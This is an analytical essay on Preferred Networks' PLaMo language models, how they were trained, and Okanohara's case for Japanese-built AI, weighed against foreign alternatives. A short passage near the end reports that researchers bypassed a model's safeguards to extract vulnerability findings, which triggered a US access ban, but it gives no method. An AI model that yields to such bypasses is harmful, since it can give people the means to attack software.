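# Daisuke Okanohara's case for Japanese foundation models, and PLaMo

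## Okanohara, Preferred Networks and how PLaMo was built

PLaMo is a series of large language models (LLMs) that Preferred Networks (PFN), an AI company in Tokyo, has been building since 2023. An LLM is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text and can then answer questions, write, translate and program. PFN trains its own models, with substantial help from the Japanese state, while several other Japanese developers adapt American or Chinese ones. Daisuke Okanohara, PFN's co-founder and president, argues that Japan has to keep the ability to train its own models.

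Okanohara holds a doctorate in information science and worked on search engines before turning to AI. As a student, Okanohara won money three times from Mitou Youth, a public fund for young engineers. The last of those projects grew into the search business of Preferred Infrastructure, which Okanohara founded in 2006 with Toru Nishikawa and others. In Gakusei Shinbun's *Transforming AI into an infrastructure that supports society*, Okanohara recalls that the two decided to commit fully to deep learning when it greatly improved image recognition in 2012. They launched Preferred Networks in March 2014, and by the end of 2015 it had capital tie-ups with NTT, the robot maker Fanuc and Toyota, according to the company's *Milestones and Awards*. Okanohara led the technical side until 26 November 2025, when Nishikawa became chair and Okanohara became chief executive, according to Preferred Networks'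 *Notice Regarding Title Changes* (2025). Okanohara also sits on the expert committee for Japan's AI guidelines for business and has written several books on AI.

### The company behind the models

Language models are only part of what PFN sells. In *生成AIの進化と未来*, a talk at the finance ministry's research institute, Okanohara (2026) divides the business into AI chips, computing power, foundation models (large models that users can adapt to many tasks) and finished products. One product, Matlantis, is a simulator that predicts how the atoms in a candidate material will behave. More than 150 organisations use it, and Okanohara heads the company that sells it. PFN began designing its MN-Core chips in 2016 and has sold the second generation to outside customers since 2024. It plans to offer the L1000 in 2027, with memory stacked directly on the processor so that a workstation can run a large LLM.

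Chips also need the most outside money. Hsiao reported in September, in *Preferred Networks eyes an IPO* (2026), that PFN was considering a stock market listing because manufacturing a chip in volume now costs more than private funding can cover. A week later PFN announced an alliance with Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, which makes power plants, aircraft and defence equipment. Under the 31 August contract, Mitsubishi Heavy will buy 10 billion yen of new PFN shares once PFN's shareholders approve, and the two companies will develop AI for infrastructure and national security, according to Preferred Networks' *三菱重工とPFN、資本業務提携契約を締結* (2026). In October the government's technology funding agency, NEDO, chose PFN and the chip designer Tenstorrent for a project on AI processors that combine optical and electronic circuits, according to Europa Press' *PFN y Tenstorrent, elegidas para proyecto NEDO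 para desarrollar xPU* (2026).

PFN split off a subsidiary, Preferred Elements (PFE), on 1 November 2023 to develop and sell foundation models, as it announced in Preferred Networks' *PFN Establishes New Subsidiary Preferred Elements* (2023). Okanohara became its president. PFN absorbed PFE on 1 July 2025 and took over its business and intellectual property. Preferred Networks' *PFN to Absorb and Merge with Subsidiary PFE* (2025) gives the reasons as stronger development, better use of management resources and wider adoption of PLaMo.

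### From PLaMo-13B to PLaMo-100B

An LLM's abilities are stored in its parameters, which are numbers that start out random. In pre-training, the network repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, and a program adjusts the parameters after each batch to make the predictions slightly better. The network can then continue any text, but it does not reliably do what a user asks. Post-training teaches it to follow requests, using much smaller sets of worked examples. Training "from scratch" means going through both stages starting from random parameters. Developers can avoid most of the expense by downloading a finished model, such as Meta's Llama, and training it further.

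PFN released its first model of this kind, the 13-billion-parameter PLaMo-13B, in September 2023. According to Okanohara (2024), in *大規模言語モデル開発の展望と今後の課題*, PFN trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens of Japanese and English in a little under a month, using 480 Nvidia A100 chips in ABCI, a public supercomputer.

Anything bigger looked unfeasible as a business. Shuji Suzuki, who leads pre-training, says in GENIAC's *Challengers Taking on Generative AI to Shape the Future* (2025) that in 2022 PFN thought the field hard to enter because of the computing it required, and committed in earnest only after hearing that GENIAC was coming. GENIAC, the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge, is a programme of the economy ministry (METI) and NEDO. It began in February 2024 and offers Japanese developers computing resources, help with data, and a forum for sharing what they learn, as an official explained in METI's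 *Aiming for a Positive Cycle in Japan's Generative AI Development and Utilization* (2024). On Suzuki's account, then, public support was a large part of why the project went ahead.

In the first round, PFE undertook to build a 100-billion-parameter (100B) model for text, images and speech, and to test the pre-training of a model ten times that size, as announced in Preferred Networks' *PFE to Develop 100B Multimodal Foundation Model* (2024). Work on PLaMo-100B started in February 2024 and pre-training ended in May, according to Nakago's *Post-training completed for PLaMo-100B, a proprietary LLM with 100 billion parameters* (2024). PFE trained the model on Nvidia H100s in Google's cloud. It had rented computers at its own expense beforehand to rehearse, but still lost time to cloud maintenance and a corrupted snapshot file, according to its interim report to the programme (Preferred Elements,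 2024). The image work was also set back when LAION, a large public image collection, went offline and PFE had to revise its goal.

The training text came to 2 trillion tokens, 1.3 trillion of them English and 0.7 trillion Japanese. *PLaMo-100B* (Abe, Chubachi and colleagues, 2024) describes a first phase of 1.5 trillion tokens, 30% of them Japanese, and a second of 0.5 trillion, half of them Japanese. Good Japanese text was scarce. For the second phase, the team went back to the raw files of 20 snapshots, from 2017 to 2024, of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They extracted the Japanese pages, filtered them and removed duplicates, which left about 460 billion tokens.

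Suzuki recalls that the development period left room for a single full training run. One can see the effect of that all through the paper. Large runs sometimes become unstable, so the engineers built in two precautions. QK normalisation rescales the quantities from which the network works out how strongly one token should bear on another. The z-loss adds a penalty

$$\left(\log \sum_i e^{x_i}\right)^2,$$

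where $x_i$ is the raw score the network gives to token $i$ of its vocabulary; the penalty discourages those scores from drifting to extremes. The run went smoothly. Whether the precautions deserve the credit, Abe and colleagues cannot tell, because finding out would take a second run of the same size, and that is too costly.

The z-loss did help the team find a problem, though nobody had planned to use it that way. To save time, the team had computed the network's last layer in a coarse 8-bit number format. The ordinary training loss looked fine, but benchmark results were poor. Smaller experiments then showed that the z-loss was far too high, so the engineers moved that layer to a 16-bit format. Developers learn this sort of thing only by training a large model, which is part of why Okanohara wants Japanese companies to do it.

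The team post-trained PLaMo in stages. It began with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on questions with good answers. Mathematics came first and everything else after, because the subjects interfered with each other when mixed. The team then used direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to favour whichever of two answers to a question is marked as better. Some of these answer pairs came from PLaMo's own output. Next, the team averaged two differently trained versions into one. It chose not to use the output of GPT-4 and other proprietary models, or any data whose licence forbids commercial use.

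PLaMo is only partly home-grown. PFN trained the parameters itself, did much of the Japanese data preparation, and gained experience from the work. But Abe and colleagues, including Okanohara, write that the training text comes mainly from public datasets and that the design closely resembles Llama 2 and Llama 3. According to METI's English account of a GENIAC event in August 2024, Okanohara called PLaMo a model built from scratch "without relying on external data or architecture", which overstates its independence.

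PFN released the pre-trained model in October 2024 for non-commercial research. It launched PLaMo Prime as a commercial service on 2 December (Preferred Networks, *PFN Launches Flagship Japan-Made Large Language Model PLaMo Prime*, 2024).

### What the trillion-parameter trial produced

The other half of the first-round plan is harder to trace. Okanohara intended to use a mixture of experts (MoE) for the model with 1 trillion parameters (1T). In an MoE, parts of the network consist of many parallel blocks, and a small router picks a few of them for each token, so the parameter count can grow without a proportional increase in computation. Preferred Elements scheduled the trial for mid-July to 15 August 2024. By May, the team had compared several ways of training an MoE and written software to spread a 1T model across many machines.

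At the closing session in September, Okanohara reported that PFE had "established a technological foundation" for building competitive models with 100B and 1T parameters, according to GENIAC (2024), and the other developers in the round voted PFE the prizes for technical difficulty and for sharing knowledge. The official result sheet, NEDO's *100B/1Tパラメータからなる大規模マルチモーダル基盤モデルの構築*, lists the 1T trial among the tasks but gives scores only on a Japanese benchmark and includes no performance results for a 1T model. The project therefore left PFE with methods and training software, but PFE has published no 1T model that outsiders could examine.

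PFE had promised only a test, so it did not break a promise. But Okanohara also wrote in his March 2024 slides that PFN would use what it learned from the trial to develop large models with its own resources. The largest base models in the two PLaMo generations since then have 31 billion parameters.

Okanohara made a better forecast in the same slides. He expected model sizes to level off at 1 to 2 trillion parameters for a while, and developers to increasingly build large models in order to make strong small ones. PFN tried to build small models this way in its second GENIAC round, which began in October 2024.

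### Making a small model do a large model's work

The new aim was to match or beat PLaMo-100B in Japanese at less than a tenth of the computing cost and power. An ordinary model uses all its parameters for every token, so one with 8 billion needs roughly 8% of the arithmetic of one with 100 billion. The smaller size brings the saving almost automatically, so the main difficulty was keeping the quality.

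PFN first planned to reach its targets with a 30B model and an MoE that would use 8 billion parameters at a time. Suzuki told GENIAC that a plain 8B model passed the targets while it was still in training, and after talks with NEDO the team dropped the MoE. Preferred Networks' *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes the four parts of the approach the team used instead.

LLMs wrote some of the training data for PLaMo-100B. The team translated good English text, including Wikipedia, into Japanese and rewrote the Japanese Wikipedia in other styles, such as questions and answers. They also graded web pages for educational value, trained a small model to imitate the grades, and used it to filter the whole Japanese web collection. For programming, an LLM described existing code in words and then wrote new code from the description, which tends to be cleaner. For mathematics, an LLM created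 new problems from existing collections and worked out the solutions with their reasoning. By January 2025 the team had 100 billion tokens of such material and was heading for 200 billion, according to GENIAC (2025). Suzuki puts 100 billion tokens at about 50 times the Japanese Wikipedia. Okanohara said in 2024 that generated text makes existing knowledge easier to learn but adds no new knowledge.

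The team trained models of about 1B, 8B and 30B parameters in sequence. Each larger model started from the weights (the learned parameters) of the previous one instead of the usual random numbers. In a trial with an 8B model, the error fell faster at first and stayed lower throughout the period they tested. The engineers concede that this advantage usually fades, or even reverses, as training goes on, but they judged the method worthwhile because nobody in their position can afford to train long enough for that to matter much.

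The team pruned the finished 31B model to an 8B network of the same general design by removing the parts that contributed least. A network pruned this way performs poorly at first and needs retraining.

**Distillation.** In the retraining, the 31B model acted as teacher. Ordinary pre-training tells the student only which token came next. A teacher supplies a probability for every token that might have come next, which is far more information per word of text. The student learns to minimise

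$$\sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the teacher's probability for token $i$ and $q_i$ the student's; the sum is zero when the two agree exactly. PLaMo 2 has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and storing that many numbers for every position in the text would take an impractical amount of memory. The team kept only the teacher's 128 likeliest tokens, nearly 800 times fewer, and saw no significant loss in preliminary tests.

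The resulting model, PLaMo 2.1 8B, matched or beat PLaMo-100B on the benchmarks in NEDO's *世界最大規模の高品質データセットの構築およびそれを用いた大規模言語モデルの開発*. An 8B model that the team trained without pruning or distillation had already scored 0.572 on a Japanese knowledge test, compared with 0.575 for PLaMo-100B. This suggests that better data, perhaps helped by the reused weights and the new design, had closed the gap before pruning. Pruning and distillation raised the score to 0.635, but the pruned model did slightly worse than the unpruned one at writing Japanese and clearly worse on a Japanese programming test.

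NEDO's sheet reports no measured running cost. Preferred Networks' *大規模言語モデル*, a dated list of announcements, shows that PFN began selling an improved PLaMo Prime in May 2025 at a quarter of the old price or less, which hints at a lower running cost. Any saving is in using the model, not in developing it. To build its small model, PFN first had to pay for a 100B model to generate the training data and a 31B model to serve as teacher.

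The method also means the phrase "from scratch" needs qualification. The larger PLaMo 2 models started from PFN's own weights rather than random parameters. PLaMo 2 used no foreign model's parameters, but Microsoft's Phi-3.5 generated most of its mathematics data.

PLaMo 2 also had a new internal design. In a standard LLM, the memory needed to produce each new token grows with the length of the text. PFN switched to Samba, which keeps memory use constant by combining Mamba, a component that maintains a fixed-size summary of all the text so far, with attention limited to a window of recent tokens. But a fixed-size summary loses details, a weakness Okanohara had pointed out in 2024. The engineers later went back to full attention through further pre-training so that the model could find facts in texts of up to 32,000 tokens. By May 2025 PFN had released PLaMo 2 8B under a licence that lets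 individuals and small businesses use it commercially. On 8 October it launched PLaMo 2.1 Prime, which added the ability to call outside tools and databases (Preferred Networks, *PFN Launches PLaMo 2.1 Prime with Enhanced AI Agent Functionality*, 2025).

### The third round and PLaMo 3

PFN also won a place in GENIAC's third round, according to its *PFN’s PLaMo Translate to Be Adopted by Japan’s Government AI Project “Gennai”* (2025), which doesn't give the theme. In April 2026 Okanohara presented PLaMo 2.1-8B-VL, an 8B model that interprets images, and mentioned awards from all three rounds, but didn't link the model to the awards. NEDO's *「ポスト 5G 情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／競争力ある生成 AI 基盤モデルの開発(GENIAC)」実施予定先一覧*, an undated list that looks like a fourth round, includes PFN for a foundation model of materials, which is closer to Matlantis than to PLaMo. Neither PFE's interim report nor NEDO's two result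 sheets give the value of the support in yen.

The state contributed text as well as computers to the next generation of PLaMo. The National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), a government research institute, has collected Japanese web pages for years. In September 2025, PFN signed a basic agreement with NICT and the cloud company Sakura Internet to develop Japanese generative AI. The joint models, PLaMo 3 NICT, come in sizes of 2B, 8B and 31B. NICT's *世界最大級の高品質な日本語データを用いた日本文化、アイデンティティーに忠実なLLMの構築* describes the work as part of a project on the public supercomputer ABCI 3.0 between April 2025 and March 2026. NICT had distilled 38.1 billion pages into 22.9 terabytes of training text, which it believes to be the largest such collection in Japanese, and has since made one of 44.3 terabytes. The paper does not specify how much of this text went into the PLaMo models.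 In return, PFN provided LLM-generated data for NICT's own 208B model, which NICT trained from scratch.

According to vLLM's *pfnet/plamo-3-nict-31b-base*, the 31B model was trained on Japanese and English and combines layers that attend to a window of recent text with layers that attend to all of it. The description no longer includes Mamba. Anyone who accepts PFN's licence can download a version of the model, but commercial users have to contact the company, according to Preferred Networks' *PLaMo 3 NICT 2604 31B Base*.

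PFN built its current flagship, PLaMo 3.0 Prime, on these models. In *I tried PLaMo 3.0 Prime*, Morishige (2026) reports that PFN released a trial version in March 2026 and the official version on 22 June, with a mode in which the model reasons before it answers.

PFN has only recently started using its own chips to train PLaMo models. On 9 November 2026 it released PLaMo 3.0 Fin, an 8B model for banks and brokers based on PLaMo 3 NICT 8B. PFN further pre-trained the base model on financial text, then applied supervised fine-tuning, followed by preference optimisation. FinWave Japan's *Preferred Networks、金融特化の小規模言語モデルPLaMo 3.0 Finを公開* (2026) reports that the supervised fine-tuning ran on PFN's MN-Core 2 and the other two steps on Nvidia H100s.

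## Okanohara's argument for building models in Japan

Okanohara made the argument most fully in the talk at the finance ministry's research institute on 24 April 2026. The talk began with four objections to Japanese-made generative AI, concerning its cost, the risk of poor results and the foreign models already on offer. Okanohara then gave six reasons to persist and concluded that it is very important to go on developing generative AI in Japan. Developing models goes further than controlling the AI Japan uses, since anyone can control an open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen, by downloading its parameters and running it on their own computers. Some of the six reasons only require Japan to control a model, while others require it to be able to make one.

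Most of Okanohara's six reasons are familiar from the wider debate on sovereign AI, meaning a country's ability to control the data, models and computers it depends on. Tanabe (2025), a researcher at the Daiwa Institute of Research, groups the problems of dependence under data and security, technical autonomy, domestic industry, and cultural fit in *世界が再注目、実現に動き出すソブリンAI*. Okanohara's reasons fit fairly well under those headings.

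### Supply, know-how and confidential data

Okanohara first argues that people in Japan should be able to keep using AI if foreign companies change the terms on which they offer frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time). Okanohara cites several recent incidents as evidence that the terms might change, and suspects that developers will keep many future models from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos because of its cybersecurity abilities. Shortages, like politics, could also limit access. Okanohara expects computing power and electricity to remain the bottleneck, and a provider that runs short of either has to turn some customers away.

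The assumption looked stronger two months later. In June the Trump administration moved to block foreign access to Anthropic's Fable model, and the Japanese government's definition of sovereign AI then shifted, according to CSIS's *Japan's Take on AI Sovereignty with Hiroki Habuka*. By August, government experts in Japan were naming service suspension and data extraction as risks of foreign AI, according to the OECD's *Japan Assesses Risks of Relying on Foreign AI for National Security* (2026).

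A fallback also has to be good enough to use. Okanohara estimates that Japan, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates are about a year behind the United States, and that China is only a few months behind. He says the length of task LLMs can handle doubles every four months, so a model that is a year behind would manage tasks about one-eighth as long. Such a model would still be far better than nothing, but during a short interruption, a Chinese open-weight model already downloaded to a Japanese server would work at least as well. Supply is a reason to build models in Japan only if the interruption lasts, because a downloaded model becomes outdated and its foreign developer may never release a successor.

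The argument therefore depends heavily on the second reason. Okanohara says that computers and data are not enough for a country to start building models, so it has to accumulate know-how beforehand. Making a leading model takes months, a team of a hundred to several thousand people, and a data centre that draws 100 megawatts to a gigawatt. Some of the knowledge comes only with practice. For example, because PFN was training a model as large as PLaMo-100B, it found out that a coarse number format was spoiling the model.

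PFN's history is mixed evidence on how slowly a company acquires such know-how. Only eight months passed between the release of PLaMo-13B and the end of pre-training for PLaMo-100B. But PFN had already spent years working on deep learning, designing its own chips and running its own supercomputers, and a company without that background would presumably need much longer. The know-how argument supports keeping some experienced teams at work, but it doesn't establish how many teams Japan needs or how large their models should be.

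Okanohara's third reason is closed operation, which means running a model inside an organisation's own network. Okanohara says some customers do not want to send confidential information abroad, where a cloud provider may analyse their requests. Later in the talk Okanohara adds that an AI does not distinguish secret from public material if it can access both. A company therefore risks more as it connects more of its files to an AI system. Demand for closed operation seems to exist, since NEDO's sheet on the second GENIAC round mentions many trials in which PFN supplied models to run on customers' own premises or developed custom ones.

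But the need for closed operation is a reason to have a model that can run locally, and it matters little whether that model is Japanese. A hospital that runs Qwen, a Chinese model, on its own server sends no patient data to China. A Japanese model also doesn't always run on Japanese machines. PFN sells PLaMo for use on customers' premises, through its own cloud service, and through Amazon's Bedrock Marketplace, according to Preferred Networks' *Generative AI foundation models*.

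### Bias, social norms and the range of Japanese

Okanohara also wants AI that isn't biased towards any particular state or ideology, and says that critics have found bias in models from China and other foreign countries. A developer who chooses the training data and writes the post-training examples can correct for bias far more thoroughly than a user can. Avoiding bias is therefore a reason to be able to build models, or at least to retrain them extensively.

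It is in tension with another of the six, that Japan needs AI which protects its culture and social norms. A model that does so leans towards one country's views by design. Okanohara seems to want people in Japan to choose those leanings. But even a Japanese developer only partly controls them if it trains mostly on public, English text, as PFN did with PLaMo-100B.

As part of his cultural argument, Okanohara says in the April slides that developers can preserve the variety of Japanese expression by including a considerable amount of Japanese in the training data. He explains the concern more clearly in a December 2025 interview, cited here from a blog summary, *Japan's "Japanese Language Shrinkage" Warning, Why Domestic AI Options Now Matter*. According to the summary, he grants that foreign frontier models may produce good Japanese, but worries that Japanese can be such a small part of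 their training data that their output converges on a narrow set of expressions, which could make the language less varied over time.

This might happen with the Japanese words for "I", for instance. Japanese has several, and the right one depends on who is speaking, to whom, and how formally. A model trained on a lot of Japanese can learn when each one fits. With little Japanese in its training data, it learns to use only the most common one well and relies on patterns from other languages for the rest. English usually dominates that data, and it has only one word for "I". Developers can make the problem worse when they run the model, because they often set it to favour likely tokens. A word that people choose one time in twenty may then turn up much less often. If people publish the output and developers collect it as training text, the next models will be trained on even fewer of the rarer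 forms.

The argument's weak point is that a small share of Japanese can still be a large amount. If 2% of a foreign model's 35 trillion training tokens were Japanese, it would have been trained on as much Japanese as PLaMo-100B, whose training data was 35% Japanese. The share could still matter because all the languages have to fit in the same parameters, but that needs testing.

A large share of Japanese in the training data doesn't guarantee variety either. Preference training can narrow a model's range of expression, and PFN uses it too. The LLM-written text in PFN's training data could also introduce some of the uniformity Okanohara fears. His argument supports collecting varied, human-written Japanese and knowing how to train on it, but it is much less clear whether the training has to start from random parameters.

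### Where 100 yen of AI spending goes

The remaining reason is Japan's digital deficit, the amount by which its spending on digital services from abroad exceeds its earnings from selling them abroad. Okanohara calls the deficit enormous and says that eliminating it would add directly to Japan's national strength. On one slide, he estimates where the money goes when a customer in Japan pays for an AI service. He bases the figures on estimates of OpenAI's costs and his feel for market prices, and warns that they may well be far off.

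Out of every 100 yen, 25 go to the company that provides the model and 75 to the cloud that runs it. Of those 75 yen, 40 go to AI servers, 15 to the cloud company itself, 10 to electricity, 7 to cooling and power equipment, and 3 to land and buildings. The 40 for servers include 28 for AI chips and 12 for chip manufacturing. Okanohara estimates that only 20 to 30 yen currently stay in Japan, and that much of the money leaves the country even when the data centre is there.

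Electricity, equipment, land and buildings add up to 20 yen, the bottom of that range. If we assume that all of this stays in Japan and the rest leaves, we can use the slide's figures to roughly estimate what each further step would achieve.

| Arrangement, with the data centre in Japan | Stays in Japan (yen) | Leaves Japan (yen) |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign model, cloud company and chips | 20 | 80 |
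| Japanese model, everything else foreign | 45 | 55 |
| Japanese model and cloud company, foreign chips | 60 | 40 |
| The same, with chips designed in Japan but manufactured abroad | 76–88 | 12–24 |

The range in the last row depends on whether the 12 yen for manufacturing is included in the 28 yen for chips or added to it.

With a Japanese model alone, more than half the money would still go abroad, and the 45 yen figure overstates what would stay in Japan. The developer has to spend part of its 25 yen on training, and PLaMo-100B was trained on foreign chips in a foreign cloud. A free foreign open-weight model could keep about as much money in Japan, because a Japanese company that hosted it would owe its developer no fee. The deficit is therefore a fairly weak reason for building models in Japan.

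Okanohara's sum also covers more than the official digital deficit, which counts payments for services but not imported servers, because those are trade in goods. If Japanese companies moved their AI work from American cloud services to their own data centres with Nvidia chips, the digital deficit would shrink, but part of the cost would reappear as hardware imports.

Okanohara prices an AI programming assistant at 8 dollars an hour, or 2.88 million yen a year for full-time use. Japan has 1.44 million programmers by Okanohara's count. If all of them used one full-time, they would spend about 4.1 trillion yen a year, and at the present split roughly 3 trillion of it would leave the country. At a tenth of that use, the outflow would be 0.3 trillion. Exports could offset some of this, and Okanohara told Gakusei Shinbun about hoping to sell Japanese AI products all over the world.

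Japan's largest model project shows how much the country still depends on foreign hardware. Noetra, whose backers include SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda, is to build a domestic model for robots and other machines, with PFN as a technology provider. Its data centre will use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, according to Imaizumi (2026), in *【ジェンスン・フアン×赤澤経産相】日本のフィジカルAIを背負って立つNoetra（ノエトラ）とは何をする会社なのか？*. Buying them will send a lot of money abroad before the model brings in any revenue.

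### Chips and "coloured" tokens

Chips are the largest single item on the slide, and Okanohara says their sellers keep 80 to 90% of the price as gross margin. A Japanese chip could save the country money by being cheaper, even if PFN earned much less on it than those sellers do.

Okanohara describes an AI data centre as a factory that turns electricity into tokens. Using figures from an Nvidia conference, Okanohara estimates that one gigawatt can produce about 23 trillion tokens a day, which would bring in about 50 billion dollars a year at 6 dollars per million tokens. Where electricity is the limit, a chip that produces twice as many tokens from the same power doubles the income, so Okanohara calls tokens per unit of power the most important measure. Okanohara presents PFN's planned L1000 as a chip that does well on this measure. The chip's efficiency also makes it possible to stack memory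 on top of the processor, because a hotter processor would damage the memory.

Efficiency may not be enough, because token prices are falling fast. Okanohara says the cost of a given level of intelligence drops to between a hundredth and a thousandth in a year. Producers can escape some of this pressure by selling what he calls "coloured" tokens, which buyers value more because a particular country or organisation produced them. For example, a ministry might pay extra for text that a Japanese company generated in Japan. Okanohara also says that fast response and reliable availability can make tokens several times to several tens of times as valuable, but the slide gives no such figure for national origin. If buyers will pay little extra for origin, Japanese producers will have to compete on price and quality.

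Japanese-designed chips would do more to reduce the deficit than to give Japan control. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures both generations of MN-Core that PFN has completed, and PFN is developing another accelerator for Samsung's 2-nanometre process. A foreign government could still interrupt supply at the factory. PFN has a basic agreement with the Japanese chipmaker Rapidus and with Sakura Internet to work towards domestic AI infrastructure, but the historian Chris Miller argued in RIETI's *AI Supply Chains* (2026) that no country is close to self-sufficient in semiconductors. The L series is still in development, and PFN agreed in November to test it together with GPUs, according to 日本時事新聞's *PFN、米MangoBoostとAI推論で基本合意* (2026).

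In the blog summary of the December interview, Okanohara says that Japan need not make everything itself, but should secure domestic options in the areas it wants to control. This doesn't seem to be a call for self-sufficiency, which would be harder to defend. The position leaves open which areas those are and whether they include chips.

PFN would profit from almost every step of this argument, because it sells models, chips and computing power. Okanohara also suggests that token factories do materials research, the field of PFN's Matlantis, when demand is low. The government helps pay for PFN's models and is also a customer. The Digital Agency's *Launch of PLaMo Translate for Use in the Government AI Project "Gennai"* announces that government staff will get PFN's translation service. The host of the April talk belongs to the ministry that draws up the national budget. SoftBank, which is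 building its own Japanese LLMs, has a similar commercial interest and describes sovereign AI as a "growth driver" in its *Interview with Head of Homegrown Generative AI Development*. PFN's interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but claims such as the L1000 delivering ten times the performance of GPUs for the same money need independent testing.

### From competitiveness in 2024 to control in 2026

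Okanohara's case for Japanese AI had been quite different two years earlier. On 14 May 2024, Okanohara told a science ministry panel that researchers needed access to the latest computers and AI models to remain competitive, that the state should promote AI in scientific research, and that more people should move between companies and universities. Okanohara offered PFN's help with building and maintaining models, but said that researchers could do competitive work without giant ones.

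Ten days later, at a trade fair, Okanohara said that Japanese companies would have a chance to win because the race no longer depended on scale alone. He said that with better data and more efficient designs, developers could match GPT-4 with a tenth of the model size and computing. PLaMo-100B, still in training, had a provisional score of 0.71 on a Japanese benchmark, compared with 0.77 for GPT-4. Neither set of slides mentions the digital deficit or the danger of losing access to foreign models.

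Okanohara's argument changed partly because he was speaking to different audiences, a science panel interested in research and a finance ministry concerned about money leaving the country. But Japan's position had also become more difficult. Okanohara still describes PLaMo's Japanese as among the best in the world, but the April slides show Japan a year behind the leaders, and his case for building models there no longer depends on catching up.

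That makes the newer argument stronger, because a country may reasonably want a fallback that is worse than what it normally uses. It is also harder to test than the claim that a Japanese model is competitive with GPT-4, which a benchmark can check. The value of a fallback depends on how likely foreign services are to stop and for how long, and Okanohara doesn't estimate either.

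## The case for using foreign models instead

In the April 2026 talk, Okanohara listed four objections to Japanese-made generative AI before answering them. Anyone can pay to use ChatGPT, Claude Code or Gemini, and the price is not especially high for what they do. Anyone can download strong open-weight models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Nvidia's Nemotron. Developing a leading model costs tens to hundreds of billions of yen, and the result may still be worse than a free model.

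Some of Okanohara's other figures make the objections harder to answer. He puts the combined investment of Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon at nearly 15 trillion yen a quarter. At that rate, they spend 1 trillion yen in about six days. The Japanese government plans to give its main model project at most that much over five years. Okanohara also says that the cost of a given level of intelligence falls at least a hundredfold in a year and that Japan is about a year behind. If he is right, by the time a Japanese developer catches up with today's best American model, its rivals will already offer the same capability at a hundredth of today's price or less.

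### Taira and the LDP white paper

Masaaki Taira, a former digital minister, thinks Japan should focus on other kinds of AI. According to Boston Global Forum's *From Hiroshima to the AI Age*, he accepted in a speech in Tokyo in June 2026 that Japan has limits in frontier language models, and said it was concentrating on physical AI, which controls robots and other machines, and vertical AI, which specialises in one industry. An AI subcommittee of the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) had argued much the same a month earlier in the party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026), which is on Taira's website.

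The subcommittee says that merely owning a general-purpose model is "strategically insufficient" for Japan, because another country could still control the chips, cloud or data it depends on. It wants Japan to secure its autonomy in defence, critical infrastructure, public administration and frontier research, and to use the best technology in the world for everything else. To guard against losing access, it wants Japan to build up the kind of influence it already has from making semiconductor equipment and wafers that the rest of the world needs. A foreign government would presumably be more reluctant to cut off a country that supplies its chip factories.

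Taira and the subcommittee are criticising a policy, not PFN. They agree with Okanohara that Japan needs domestic options only in the areas it wants to control, and differ from him mainly over whether general-purpose language models are one of those areas.

Focusing on robots and specialised models is also risky. The subcommittee admits that the factory data Japan would rely on is scattered across companies in different formats, and that worries about privacy and trade-secret law discourage companies from sharing it. China is already mass-producing humanoid robots and cutting their prices. Robots also need a foundation model, and the subcommittee lists foundation models among Japan's weaknesses. Japan would therefore still have to choose between building a base model and using someone else's.

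An objection to PFN in particular could start from the size of its models. Murata (2026) reports in *なぜいま30Bクラスのオープンモデルが“熱い”のか* that Meta, Nvidia and Alibaba released open models of around 30 billion parameters one after another in the summer of 2026. Murata mentions a Japanese model, LLM-jp-4 33B, and a 27-billion-parameter model that outscores Claude Opus 4.6. The largest base models in the two latest PLaMo generations have 31 billion parameters. PFN is therefore using public support to compete in a size class where customers can choose among several free models. Models of this size are useful because a company can run them on its own machines, but it can do the same with the free ones.

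### Buying, adapting and combining

A Japanese company that doesn't want to train a model from scratch can buy access to a frontier model, which gives it the most capable AI available while another company pays for development. It can also write its software so that it can switch between providers. That protects the company if one developer raises its prices or withdraws a model, but not if the US government restricts all American models at once.

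Adapting an open-weight model gives the company more control. The company continues pre-training the downloaded model on Japanese text, then post-trains it for its own customers. The extra training can be far shorter than training from scratch, but it has to include some of the kinds of data the model was originally trained on, or the model starts to lose abilities.

The developer also inherits choices it might not have made, such as the vocabulary of tokens. If the original developer chose the vocabulary mainly for English, it may split Japanese into many small pieces, which makes every page slower and more expensive to process. The new developer can replace the vocabulary, but the model then has to learn to use the new tokens. A developer that starts from scratch can choose a vocabulary that suits Japanese.

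Sakana AI, a Tokyo company led by the former Google researcher David Ha, first became known for merging existing open models into new ones. Its valuation had reached about 400 billion yen by October 2026, according to 東洋経済オンライン's *【Sakana AI CEOに直撃】 元Google研究者が語るグローバルAIの現在地* (2026). A Japanese AI company can evidently attract investors without first training a giant model of its own. But merging only works if other developers keep releasing good models.

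### What happened when the US restricted Fable

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to stop any foreign national from using either version, inside or outside the United States. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that a US official had confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

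Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. The government had acted on a report from Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities.

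The White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration wanted Fable back on general release as soon as Anthropic fixed the problem, according to InfoQ (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July. Mythos returned first to some American organisations, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, including those abroad.

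People in Japan had therefore lost a three-day-old model for less than three weeks. A company that had moved its work to Fable could go back to whatever it had been using on 8 June. Other American models were still on sale, so few customers would have needed a Japanese model that was a year behind.

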